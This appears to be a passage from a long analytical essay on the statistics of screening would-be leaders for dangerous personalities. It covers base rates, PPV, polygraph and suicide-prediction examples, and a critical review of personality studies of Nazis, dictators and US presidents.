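hit rate = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)

A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity classifies 80% of people correctly, whatever share of them is dangerous. If 20% of the group is dangerous, declaring everyone harmless is also correct 80% of the time. If 5% is dangerous, declaring everyone harmless is correct 95% of the time, which makes it more accurate than the test, even though the test still separates dangerous people from harmless ones as well as before.

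The guess has a hit rate of 1 − base rate. Requiring the test to beat it, and rearranging, gives

sensitivity × base rate > (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

The left side is the share of the group that the test flags correctly, and the right side is the share it flags wrongly. A test therefore beats the guess only if its PPV is above 50%. At a base rate of 0.2%, this requires a likelihood ratio above 499. The moderate and high ratings in Fazel and colleagues' review had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

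Meehl and Rosen complained that researchers "virtually never" reported base rates, which made most psychological tests hard or impossible to evaluate. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also noticed colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as if it were its PPV. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons still neglected base rates to some degree. In one of its examples, a patient with a 5% chance of a broken wrist bone tests positive on a scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity. The chance of a fracture rises to only about 15%.

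### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the recording to judge whether the person is lying. The U.S. National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew on 57 studies of its accuracy and concluded that polygraph tests could distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance when the questions were about a specific event, at least for people who had not learned how to beat the test. But government agencies also used the polygraph to screen their staff for spies, with no specific event to ask about.

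To show what this would involve, the council imagined 10,000 employees, of whom 10 were spies, taking a test with an AUC of 0.90. It thought the real polygraph was less accurate than that. The results depend on where the agency sets the cut-off:

| | Cut-off set to catch most spies | Cut-off set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
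| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| PPV | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the second cut-off, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. It also fails Meehl and Rosen's standard, because declaring everyone loyal would be correct 99.9% of the time.

If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the cut-off. The National Research Council calculated results for many combinations of accuracy, cut-off and base rate, and found that the base rate mattered by far the most. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a test produces about 1,000 times as many false positives for each true positive as it does when half the group is guilty.

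The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees, and that a failed test should at most lead to a detailed investigation. Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for people who test positive. There is no such follow-up test for future dictators, just as there was none for spies.

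The council did think polygraph screening might deter some spies and prompt some confessions, because people believe it works. A psychopathy test would probably do this less, because a callous candidate may have no secret crime to confess, though fear of failing might persuade a few not to stand. The council also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. A leadership test could do similar damage if a dangerous candidate passed and cited the result as proof of good character.

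### Predicting suicide from 35 million records

The polygraph is an old technique, and modern methods with much more data might do better. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies in which computers searched health records and similar data for patterns that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases.

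Pooled specificity was between 91% and 95%, and pooled sensitivity between 45% and 82%. The pooled likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, far higher than those of the violence tools. Spittal and colleagues then worked out what a ratio of 10, slightly above the highest pooled figure, would mean for different groups of people over one year. They also tried a hypothetical ratio of 50:

| Outcome | Base rate | PPV if the ratio is 10 | PPV if the ratio is 50 |
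|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment | 16% | 66% | 91% |

If an algorithm with a ratio of 10 were used to screen the general population, 999 of every 1,000 people it flagged would not die by suicide that year. A ratio of 50 would help, but Spittal and colleagues explain that high ratios generally require a specificity of at least 97%. A cut-off that strict usually misses most people who go on to harm themselves. They concluded that the algorithms were no better than traditional checklists and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get treatment.

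The highest sensitivity, 82%, came from case-control studies, in which researchers compare people who have already harmed themselves with people who have not. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group, sensitivity was only 45% or 46%. The case-control design can also make a PPV look far better than it would be in practice, because the researchers decide how many cases to include. Among the reviewed studies, Cansel's in Turkey compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Attempters made up 45% of the sample, and the PPV was 84%. Simon's American study followed patients after millions of mental health visits. Its algorithm had a higher likelihood ratio than Cansel's (11.0 against 6.2), yet its PPV was 0.3% because very few patients died by suicide within 90 days.

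Comparing the personalities of a dozen famous tyrants and a dozen decent leaders is a case-control study in which half the leaders are tyrants. A trait that separates the two groups well could still be a poor guide to a real list of candidates, where future tyrants are much rarer.

### Ten thousand plausible future leaders

Suppose that one or more countries test 10,000 people who might plausibly hold supreme power one day, and that 20 of them would commit a mass atrocity. Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93%. These figures are generous, because they match the better results for predicting suicide, where researchers had hundreds of thousands of cases to learn from. No test of future leaders has come close to this accuracy.

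The test flags 80% of the 20 dangerous people, which is 16, and 7% of the 9,980 harmless people, which is about 699:

| | Would commit an atrocity | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 699 | 715 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,281 | 9,285 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Of the 715 people the test flags, 16 would commit an atrocity, so the PPV is 2.2%. The test flags about 44 harmless people for each dangerous one, and it still misses four people who would commit an atrocity.

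Raising the sensitivity hardly changes the PPV. Finding all 20 dangerous people would raise it only to 2.8%. To reach a PPV of 50% while finding 16 of the 20, the test could flag only 16 of the 9,980 harmless people. That is a false-positive rate of 0.16%, so specificity would have to rise from 93% to about 99.84%. No current psychological method comes close to predicting violence with that specificity while also finding 80% of violent people.

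Supporters of screening can fairly object that Meehl and Rosen's standard counts every mistake equally, even though missing a future Stalin is much worse than excluding a harmless politician. The test excludes 16 dangerous people and 699 harmless ones, so it is better than excluding nobody if one would accept at least 44 wrongful exclusions to keep out one dangerous person.

A related defense is that a flag can prompt a closer check without deciding anything. In the 2012 blog post *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*, the security expert Schneier called an American program to detect hostile intent at airports useless. He quoted a calculation showing that if one traveler in a million is a terrorist, a system that is right 99.99% of the time falsely accuses 99 people for each terrorist it finds. (The NSA's SKYNET program, which searched phone records for terrorist couriers,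 had the same problem.) One reader replied that airports already treated every passenger as a suspect, so nearly everyone would be better off if a system could clear 95% of them and send only 5% for a closer search. Another reader answered that this works only if there are no terrorists among the 95%.

Both readers' points apply to leaders. Investigating the pasts of 715 people is much cheaper than investigating 10,000, and the 715 include most of the dangerous ones. But the agency has stopped looking at the rest, four of whom are dangerous. The defense also depends on a flag staying confidential and leading only to a closer look, which would be hard to guarantee in politics.

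The agency can also raise the PPV by waiting until fewer candidates remain. Suppose it tests only the 1,000 finalists for supreme power, and all 20 dangerous people are still among them. The base rate is now 2%. The test flags the same 16 dangerous people but only about 69 of the 980 harmless ones, so the PPV is about 19%.

That improvement depends on every dangerous person reaching the final group while nine in ten harmless people drop out. If dangerous people dropped out at the same rate as everyone else, two of the 1,000 people left would be dangerous and the PPV would still be 2.2%. Waiting also means testing people who are already powerful. A finalist may command an army, run a ministry or lead a party with millions of supporters, and can discredit the test or defy the result much more easily than a junior politician can.

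### How common dangerous leaders really are

The figure of 20 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. One way to check it is to divide the number of mass killings by the number of national leaders. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) presented a dataset of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. A later version covers leaders to the end of 2015, according to the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page, and RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, lists 3,409 entries for that version. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) records 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017 in which an organized armed force deliberately killed members of an ethnic, religious or political group.

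Dividing 201 by 3,409 gives 5.9%, but the figure is very rough. The data on leaders cover about twice as many years as the data on killings, which makes it too low. But it is also inflated because Butcher and colleagues include killings by rebels and count episodes with as few as 25 deaths in a year, and because one leader may be responsible for several episodes.

A better comparison uses the same period and a higher threshold. Princeton University's *Political Leaders’ Affiliation Database* page lists 1,044 effective national leaders between 1989 and 2018. The Early Warning Project's threshold for a mass killing is 1,000 civilian deaths. If mass killings that meet it begin in one or two countries a year, there would have been 30 to 60 in those 30 years, or 3% to 6% of the number of leaders. Rebels began some of them, so the share of leaders responsible must be lower. 1% to 3% seems a reasonable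 guess.

This is roughly ten times the assumed 0.2%, but the two figures measure different things. If only one in ten plausible leaders ever governs, and 2% of those who govern commit an atrocity, then 20 of the original 10,000 will do so. Screening, however, is supposed to identify people who would commit an atrocity if they gained power, including people who never do. If those who fall short resemble those who succeed, about 200 of the 10,000 are dangerous in that sense. With the same test, the results for 10,000 people would be:

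| Base rate | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | PPV | Specificity needed for a PPV of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 700 | 0.1% | 99.99% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 699 | 2.2% | 99.84% |
| 1% | 80 | 693 | 10% | 99.2% |
| 2% | 160 | 686 | 19% | 98.4% |
| 6% | 480 | 658 | 42% | 94.9% |

The case for screening is stronger if the base rate is 2%, although four in five flagged people are still harmless. At 6%, a PPV of 50% requires a specificity within the range that the suicide algorithms achieved, though their sensitivity was lower. Critics who rely on a very low base rate should therefore say whether they are counting people who will commit an atrocity or people who would if they had the chance.

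The risk also varies widely between countries around the worldwide average. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that in December 2025 the Early Warning Project put India's chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026 at 7.5%, the highest for any country not already experiencing large-scale violence. That figure includes killings by groups other than the government. The risk from any one candidate in a stable democracy is probably far below the worldwide average.

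The base rate also varies between types of leader. Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, found that revolutionary leaders were more likely than others to begin a genocide or political mass murder between 1955 and 2004. Their risk was higher not only in the chaos just after the revolution but also when they had ruled for ten to 25 years. Among revolutionary leaders, only those whose ideology excluded some group of people had a significantly higher risk. Leaders who had seized power unlawfully in other ways, such as through a coup, did not.

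Kim's results suggest that screeners could raise the base rate by concentrating on revolutionaries with exclusionary ideologies. But screeners don't need a psychological test to find these revolutionaries, who are also the least likely to let a state agency test them.

Because PPV changes with the base rate, an agency could not assume that a test result indicates the same risk in different countries. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* makes this point about ordinary violence. If the share of high-risk people who become violent varies with the local rate of violence, a high-risk rating does not correspond to a fixed probability of violence. Leaders in Denmark and in a country recovering from civil war might get the same score but present very different risks.

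### Outcomes that nobody sees

To measure specificity, researchers need a group of people known to be harmless, so they can count how many the test flags. For leaders, the only such group comes from the small number who have governed. If an agency barred all 715 people flagged in the example, nobody would see what they would have done with power, and the agency could not tell from its records whether 16, all 715 or none of the exclusions were correct.

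Polygraph examiners also often have no way to find out whether the person they tested was guilty, because agencies tend to use the polygraph when other evidence is weak. If investigators treat the result as final, they stop looking for evidence that could prove it wrong. Skeptical Inquirer (2005) repeats an anecdote about an examiner who told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and that nobody had ever shown him to be wrong.

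The Baxstrom ruling gave researchers a rare chance to check the doctors' predictions. A similar test of screening for dangerous leaders is unlikely, because it would require letting several hundred people judged dangerous govern countries.

Researchers could instead score all candidates, seal the results and let elections proceed as usual. This would avoid barring anyone, but it would be slow. If a test flags none of n harmless leaders, researchers can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is no higher than about 3 / n. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.16% would therefore take about 1,870 harmless leaders with no false alarms. At a rate of 1,044 leaders in 30 years, reaching that number would take more than 50 years, even if researchers tested every national leader in the world before they took office. The test's sensitivity would also be uncertain. If it flagged 16 of 20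 leaders who later committed atrocities, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 94%. The researchers would also have to keep silent while people they had scored as dangerous took office.

Outcomes would also be an ambiguous measure of a test's accuracy. If the test flagged a leader who wanted to massacre a minority but was stopped by the army and the courts, the result would count as a false positive. The test might therefore seem less accurate than it is in countries with strong institutions, where fewer dangerous leaders get the opportunity to do harm.

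Hidden outcomes also distort how an agency sets its cut-off, because everyone will know if it clears someone who becomes a dictator, but nobody can prove that someone it barred would have governed well. An agency that wants to protect its reputation therefore has a reason to flag more and more people, and its own statistics will not show how many good leaders it has barred.

### Testing the same people again

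A strong reply to all of this is that one test need not be enough. A patient with a positive screening test has another test, and only those who are positive again receive treatment. If an agency excludes people only when they fail every test, and the tests make their mistakes independently, then the National Research Council explains that both the sensitivities and the false-positive rates multiply. Using the same test accuracy and the same 10,000 people, of whom 20 are dangerous, this gives:

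| Independent tests failed | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 699 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 13 | 49 | 21% |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 75% |

Three tests would identify half of the dangerous people and wrongly flag only about three others. If three independent tests this good could be found, the low base rate would no longer be a decisive objection to screening.

The agency would have to flag only people who failed every test. If failing any one test were enough, each test would add false positives, and two independent tests would flag about 19 of the 20 dangerous people and 1,348 harmless ones. This could easily happen in politics if a party, an electoral commission and a court could each reject a candidate.

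But independence is very hard to achieve. According to *Application of Bayes' Theorem in Valuating Depression Tests Performance*, the results of imperfect psychological tests are generally correlated even among people with the same true condition. A harmless politician who is blunt and arrogant may do badly in an interview, on a questionnaire and in former colleagues' assessments because of those same traits. An enemy's false story may also reach both the investigator and the psychologist.

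Let f be the false-positive rate of each test, here 7%, and let r be the correlation between the two tests' results among harmless people. The chance that both tests flag a harmless person is

f² + r × f × (1 − f)

With r at zero this is 0.49%, but even a modest correlation makes it several times larger. If the same correlation applies among dangerous people, two tests give:

| Correlation | Dangerous people flagged twice | Harmless people flagged twice | PPV |
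|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 49 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 114 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 179 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 374 | 4% |
| 1 | 16 | 699 | 2.2% |

A correlation of 0.5 removes most of the benefit of the second test. Two questionnaires about callousness could easily be that closely related.

Better measurement would only partly solve this problem, because even a perfect test of psychopathy would flag psychopaths who would never commit an atrocity. If psychopathy is as common among the 10,000 as Sanz-García and colleagues estimated for the general population using the PCL-R, about 120 of them are above the cutoff. Suppose the test finds all 120, and suppose, generously, that all 20 dangerous people are among them. The PPV is still only 17%, because the other 100 would never commit an atrocity. Repeating the test, or using another accurate test of psychopathy, would flag the same 100 people. To tell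 them apart from the 20, the agency would need a different kind of evidence, such as how each person had used power in a smaller office.

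## What studies of leaders' personalities have found

Calculations like these depend on the assumption that people who would commit atrocities differ from other leaders in some way a test could detect. Psychologists have looked for such a difference since the 1940s. They have tested captured leaders, profiled living ones from a distance and asked historians to rate dead ones. A screening agency, though, would have to judge people before they took power and without knowing how they would use it. The most relevant study would therefore use evidence from before the leader took office, hide the outcome from the raters and include leaders who did no great harm. Few studies meet more than one of these conditions.

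### The Nuremberg inkblots

In 1945 the Allies put 21 senior Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. Many people assumed that such men must be mad. President Roosevelt had called Hitler "a nut", according to *Psychology at Nuremberg* in the Jewish Review of Books. Two Americans at the prison, the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert, gave the defendants the Rorschach test, in which a person says what each of ten inkblots might be and points out what in the blot suggested it. A trained examiner scores the content of the answers and how the person arrived at them, including whether shape, shading or color prompted them.

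*Anatomy of Malice* (Dimsdale, 2013), a lecture on these tests, describes a very unhappy partnership between Kelley, a Rorschach expert who spoke no German, and Gilbert, who spoke German but had little experience with the test. Both concluded that the defendants were sane, but Gilbert thought they were narcissistic psychopaths, aggressive and unfeeling behind a friendly front. Kelley thought they were basically ordinary people shaped by their surroundings, and that men as domineering and conscienceless as Göring could be found anywhere "behind big desks deciding big affairs". A good test might have singled these men out if Gilbert was right, but if Kelley was right, it would also have flagged a great many executives and officials.

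Kelley had one apparent success. He saw signs of frontal lobe damage in the inkblot test answers of Robert Ley, who had suppressed Germany's labor unions. After Ley hanged himself, an army pathologist reported long-standing degeneration in that part of his brain. But Ley had a history of head injuries, a stammer and a drinking problem, so Kelley had reasons besides the inkblots to suspect brain damage.

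The full records from Gilbert's tests first appeared in 1975, in Florence Miale and Michael Selzer's book *The Nuremberg Mind*. Miale and Selzer knew whose answers they were reading, and found a uniform group of psychopaths, "distinctly savage and devilish". Kirkus Reviews called their interpretations "far too crude and arbitrary". When Hans Frank, who had governed occupied Poland, shifted his attention from the black part of a blot to the white, they took this as a sign of ethical instability.

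Molly Harrower, a leading Rorschach expert, doubted that the defendants were so alike. In 1947 she asked ten other experts to review their records, but none agreed to do it. Looking back, she said that psychologists of the time expected evil to be "a tangible scoreable element in psychological tests". In 1976 ten experts agreed to take part. She mixed the Nazis' records with those of Unitarian ministers and psychiatric patients and removed the names.

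Harrower first asked the experts to sort the records in whatever way made most sense. They sorted them by how well each person seemed to be functioning, which put Nazis, ministers and patients together. She then told them that each set of records came from a single group, and gave them a list of possible groups that included war criminals. Their guesses for the Nazis included members of the middle class, clergy and "superior adults" in prominent positions. For the psychiatric patients, they included political assassins, people facing a death sentence and clergy.

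According to HCPLive's *Were the Nazis Certifiably Insane?*, psychiatrists once hoped that the inkblots might help predict who would become a criminal. In Harrower's study, experts could not even recognize people who had already committed crimes. This may be because the defendants had no personality type in common, or because the Rorschach is too blunt to detect one. Her study is much better evidence against Miale and Selzer, since it suggests that they found savagery in the records partly because they knew whose records they were.

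The circumstances of the tests also make the answers hard to interpret. Jewish Currents quotes Dimsdale asking who knows what counts as a strange answer from a jailed cabinet minister facing death. The answers may also have changed between sittings. Dimsdale reports that Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, saw two men talking about a crime in the second card. The magazine Discover quotes Hess describing the same card as a cross-section of an insect and the mask of an "island savage". The difference is probably because the examiners repeated some of the tests, but a trait that shows up in only one of two sittings is not much use to a screening agency.

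Harrower wondered whether the Nuremberg defendants were more like senior executives than killers, and whether camp guards would have given more revealing answers. But the defendants are more relevant than guards to screening leaders, because they held senior positions.

### Profiles from a distance

Most dictators are never examined by a psychologist, so intelligence agencies have tried to profile them from other people's accounts. In the spring of 1943 William Donovan, who ran the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), America's wartime intelligence agency, asked for a study of Hitler. According to the history website PHDN, Donovan wanted to know what made Hitler "tick" and what Hitler might do next. The psychoanalyst Walter Langer, who never met Hitler, produced a 249-page report.

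In his report, Langer famously predicted that Hitler would kill himself, which Hitler did just before Germany surrendered, as the CIA's *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer* recounts. Lee's review of the report, *Hitler*, adds that Langer considered eight ways Hitler's rule might end and judged suicide the most likely. The Village Voice's *Before the ‘Goldwater Rule’ and Trump* credits him with several other correct predictions as the war turned against Germany. In a second OSS study (1943), the Harvard psychologist Henry Murray also named suicide as the most likely end.

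These were real forecasts, which are rare in this field. But Hitler had often threatened to kill himself, as Langer pointed out, so a well-informed observer might have made the same prediction without psychoanalysis. Murray's report adds little independent support, because Langer listed Murray as a collaborator on his own report. Langer was also sure of things that look much less sound today. Lee notes that Langer thought Hitler was "feminine", citing his walk, his hands and his weeping, and saw the movement's cult of toughness as compensation. The Village Voice mentions several pages of speculation about rumors of Hitler's sexual habits.

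Judging how far to trust such profiles would require a list of all their forecasts, including the failures. Housden (2017), a historian who has written about Murray's report, says that nobody has produced an overarching history of profiling. Without one, people will tend to remember the profile that correctly predicted Hitler's suicide. In any case, Langer and Murray were predicting how a dictator would behave in defeat, when Hitler was already known to be dangerous by 1943.

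Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal later tried a more systematic method, a questionnaire on personality disorders that informants fill in about someone else. Five academic experts rated Hitler, 11 Iraqis who had lived under Saddam Hussein rated him, and a South Korean psychiatrist rated Kim Jong-il. In *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?* (2009), Coolidge and Segal report that all three dictators scored high on the same six disorders, including sadistic, paranoid, antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders.

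A standard questionnaire makes the three profiles comparable, but every informant already knew what these men had done. Someone who knows that Saddam Hussein gassed Kurdish villages is unlikely to rate him low on sadism. Kim's profile also depends on one person's opinion. Coolidge and Segal left out leaders who committed no atrocities. Informants might have given a harsh autocrat from that group much the same profile, in which case the six disorders would describe how people see autocrats in general.

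### American presidents

Studies of American presidents cover a whole population of leaders, good and bad. In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) used a survey in which 121 biographers and other experts filled in a long personality questionnaire about the 42 presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush. The experts described each president as he was in the five years before he took office. The researchers then used published formulas to estimate psychopathic traits from the answers.

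They were most interested in fearless dominance, a mixture of charm, social confidence, physical courage and freedom from anxiety. It belongs to some accounts of psychopathy, though other psychologists doubt that it is central. Impulsive antisociality covers poor self-control, egocentricity, manipulation and blaming others. Lilienfeld and colleagues also estimated the two factors of the PCL-R. Watts, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism*, applied the same approach to narcissism. The main results were:

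| Trait | Presidents compared with the public, in standard deviations | Correlation between two experts' ratings | Link with rated performance | Link with misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearless dominance | +0.42 | 0.56 | Positive | None found |
| Impulsive antisociality | +0.06 | 0.34 | None found | Positive |
| PCL-R factor 1 (callous, grandiose, manipulative) | +0.74 | 0.31 | None found | Positive |
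| PCL-R factor 2 (impulsive, antisocial) | +0.13 | 0.42 | Almost none | Positive |
| Grandiose narcissism | +0.78 | 0.68 | Positive | Positive |

Bolder presidents got better marks from historians for persuading the public, handling crises and dealing with Congress, but fearless dominance typically accounted for only 3% to 6% of the variation in those marks. Lilienfeld and colleagues calculated these figures from the 177 ratings. Using the 42 presidents as the sample size would make the figures about four times as large, but most of the variation would still have other causes. The results don't mean that psychopaths make good presidents, because someone needs to score high on both fearless dominance and impulsive antisociality to look psychopathic. Theodore Roosevelt had the highest score for fearless dominance but was only slightly above average on impulsive antisociality.

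The results for factor 1 are more relevant to screening, because Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who score high on it and low on factor 2. Presidents scored well above the public on factor 1. Historians rated presidents with higher scores no better or worse at the job, but these presidents were more likely to face impeachment resolutions in Congress, and experts rated their character lower. These findings give some support to screening, but experts agreed less about factor 1 than about any other trait in the table.

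Presidents' high average also makes it harder to choose a cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of the public score more than two standard deviations above the public's average. If presidents' scores are equally spread out but average 0.74 standard deviations higher, about 10% of presidents would be above that line. A cut-off based on the public's scores would therefore flag more than four times as many presidents as expected, even if none of them would become a mass murderer. The gap may also be partly artificial, because psychologists designed this version of the questionnaire for relatives, friends and acquaintances, who may well rate a person more kindly than a biographer would.

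Watts and colleagues found that grandiose narcissism, the flamboyant and domineering kind, was associated with higher standing in a composite of 12 polls of historians. It accounted for 2.7% of the variation in standing and 11.3% of the variation in a scale of unethical behavior that included stealing, cheating on taxes and abusing power. They ran 120 tests, covering three measures of narcissism and 40 outcomes. Chance alone would make about six of these significant at the 5% level, but 24 were. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, although many of the outcomes overlap.

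The five presidents with the highest scores for grandiose narcissism were Lyndon Johnson, Theodore Roosevelt, Andrew Jackson, Franklin Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy. A strict test for this trait would have kept out Jackson, whose policy of forcing Native Americans from their land led to thousands of deaths. It would also have kept out Franklin Roosevelt, who led the country through most of the Second World War, and Johnson, who signed the Civil Rights Act.

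### Autocrats and their rivals

No American president has been a dictator, so studies of presidents cannot show whether dictators have a distinctive personality. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, came closer to testing this by comparing 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Putin, Erdoğan, Orbán, Duterte and Trump, with 143 other candidates. All had competed in national elections between 2016 and 2019. After each election, an average of six scholars who knew the country's politics rated each candidate on short scales scored from 0 to 4.

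The autocrats averaged 3.05 for psychopathy, against 2.15 for the other leaders. They also scored higher on narcissism (3.39 against 2.77) and Machiavellianism (2.83 against 2.18) and lower on agreeableness and emotional stability. Nai and Toros report the difference in psychopathy as 0.67 standard deviations, but they seem to have used a formula for groups of equal size. With 14 autocrats and 143 other leaders, their figures imply a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large.

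If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a difference of 1.2 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 0.80, which is better than the violence tools achieved in independent studies. Yet a cut-off low enough to catch 11 of the 14 autocrats would also flag about 52 of the 143 others, so only roughly 18% of the candidates flagged would be autocrats (the PPV). That figure depends on one candidate in 11 being an autocrat, and most of these autocrats have never committed a mass killing.

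The real difference may be smaller. Nai and Toros chose the 14 because observers commonly describe them as autocrats, and included only those who had won power. The conduct that earned them this reputation, such as threatening opponents and the press, is also evidence an expert would use to call them callous. Several had already governed for years when the experts rated them. All 14 were on the right, while the experts leaned slightly left. When the autocrats were compared only with other right-wing candidates, their lead in psychopathy fell from 0.9 points to 0.5.

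It would also be hard to set a cutoff score for dangerous leaders. Emmanuel Macron was among the candidates who scored above 3.5 for narcissism, along with Putin and Silvio Berlusconi. Putin had the highest emotional stability of the 14. He also scored fairly high on strategic planning, unlike the typical autocrat, according to the Amsterdam School of Communication Research, ASCoR (2020). A test based on the traits of the average strongman might therefore be least likely to identify the most patient ones.

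Dark traits may also help candidates win elections. Nai analyzed expert ratings of 122 candidates in 55 national elections and found that those with higher psychopathy scores did better, as did those rated more conscientious or open. If this is right, excluding everyone with a high psychopathy score would remove many successful candidates. But the experts may have known the results when they rated the candidates, and winning can make a candidate seem ruthless.

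### Who uses force

Studies of war look at an outcome closer to the harm that screening is meant to prevent. As Althaus and Baumann note, Gallagher and Allen (2014) found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism, one component of agreeableness, were less likely to use military force. But a president can use force to stop a massacre, so the finding does not show that less altruistic presidents did more harm. The experts who rate a president's altruism also know which wars he fought, and this could influence their ratings.

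For *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis studied the lives of more than 2,400 national leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. They used biographical facts, such as education, military service and time as a rebel, instead of personality ratings. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most likely to start armed disputes with other states. Leaders who had seen combat tended to be more cautious, at least in democracies.

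The study by Horowitz and his colleagues probably has the best design of any study of leaders' backgrounds. Whether someone fought in a war is a matter of record, so it matters much less if the researcher knows what the leader later did. Most of the facts date from before the leader took power, and the dataset includes thousands of peaceful years. But threatened countries may choose former soldiers as leaders and would have fought anyway. The study uses statistical controls to allow for this, but they cannot remove the problem entirely.

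The predictors these studies found are also poor grounds for excluding candidates. One of them, military service without combat, is shared by many harmless politicians. The information is already public, so voters who care about it do not need a test.

### How hindsight inflates the link

Hindsight affects most of these studies to some degree. In an experiment, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as though they did not know it. They also judged the facts pointing toward it more relevant. A historian describing Stalin as he was in 1917 must similarly try to ignore the purges, after spending years learning about them.

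The studies differ in how exposed they are to this problem:

| Study | Did raters know what the leaders had done? | Did it include harmless leaders? | Does the evidence predate power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrower's inkblot study | No | No, only ministers and patients | No |
| Langer's report on Hitler | Yes, up to 1943 | No | Partly |
| Coolidge and Segal | Yes | No | No |
| Lilienfeld and colleagues; Watts and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The ratings describe that period, but experts made them later |
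| Nai and Toros | Yes | Yes | For some candidates |
| Gallagher and Allen | Yes | Yes | As for Lilienfeld |
| Horowitz, Stam and Ellis | Yes, but the data are mostly facts | Yes | Mostly |

The effect on a study's results is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that leaders who go on to do great harm really do score higher on some dark trait, but only by 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose also that raters who know about the harm push these leaders' scores up by another 0.5. Then

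observed difference = true difference + hindsight = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8

and the study will report an AUC of about 0.71. An agency testing candidates in advance would get only the 0.3, which gives an AUC of about 0.58. With a cut-off that flags 20% of harmless leaders, the study would suggest that the test catches 48% of the dangerous ones. In practice it would catch about 29%. The 0.5 is invented, but no study of leaders has measured the true figure, so nobody knows how much to subtract.

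Althaus and Baumann concede it is plausible that biographers overlook dark traits in leaders who did good. If biographers do, they add to the problem before any expert fills in a questionnaire, and even a rater who relied only on evidence from before the leader took office would have a one-sided record.

Lilienfeld and colleagues give three reasons why hindsight cannot fully explain their results. The experts were rating ordinary traits and did not know that their answers would be used to estimate boldness. Boldness predicted things not obviously connected with it, such as good relations with Congress. And most of the links remained after the researchers accounted for intelligence, extraversion and other traits.

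These replies are partly convincing, especially the last. But an expert can remember a successful president as calm and assertive without thinking about psychopathy, and a charming president might be expected to get on with Congress. Lilienfeld and colleagues also emphasize objective outcomes, such as impeachment resolutions, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. The personality ratings are still opinions, however, and hindsight may affect them, since an expert who rates how honest Richard Nixon was before 1969 already knows about Watergate.

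Some average association probably remains even after a generous allowance for hindsight, because the gap between Nai and Toros's autocrats and their rivals seems too large to come entirely from the raters' knowledge. Personality also seems to matter more where institutions leave a leader free to act, as Jones and Olken's results on growth suggest. But no study described here scored leaders before they took power, fixed a cut-off in advance and then counted how many people on each side of it committed atrocities. None therefore provides a sensitivity, specificity or PPV that an agency could use to judge an individual candidate.

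### Traits that power creates

Everything so far assumes that dangerous leaders were already dangerous as candidates. Althaus and Baumann cite evidence that dark traits are relatively stable over a lifetime and partly genetic. But most of that research is on ordinary people, so it may not show whether these traits stay stable in leaders who spend ten years surrounded by subordinates afraid to contradict them.

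David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that power itself can change a person. In *Hubris Syndrome: An Acquired Personality Disorder?* (2009), they list 14 signs, such as excessive confidence in one's own judgment, contempt for advice and a belief that only history or God can judge one's actions. Half overlap with narcissistic personality disorder, and five belong to no other disorder. A diagnosis requires at least three signs, including at least one of those five. The syndrome appears only after someone gains power and usually fades once they lose it.

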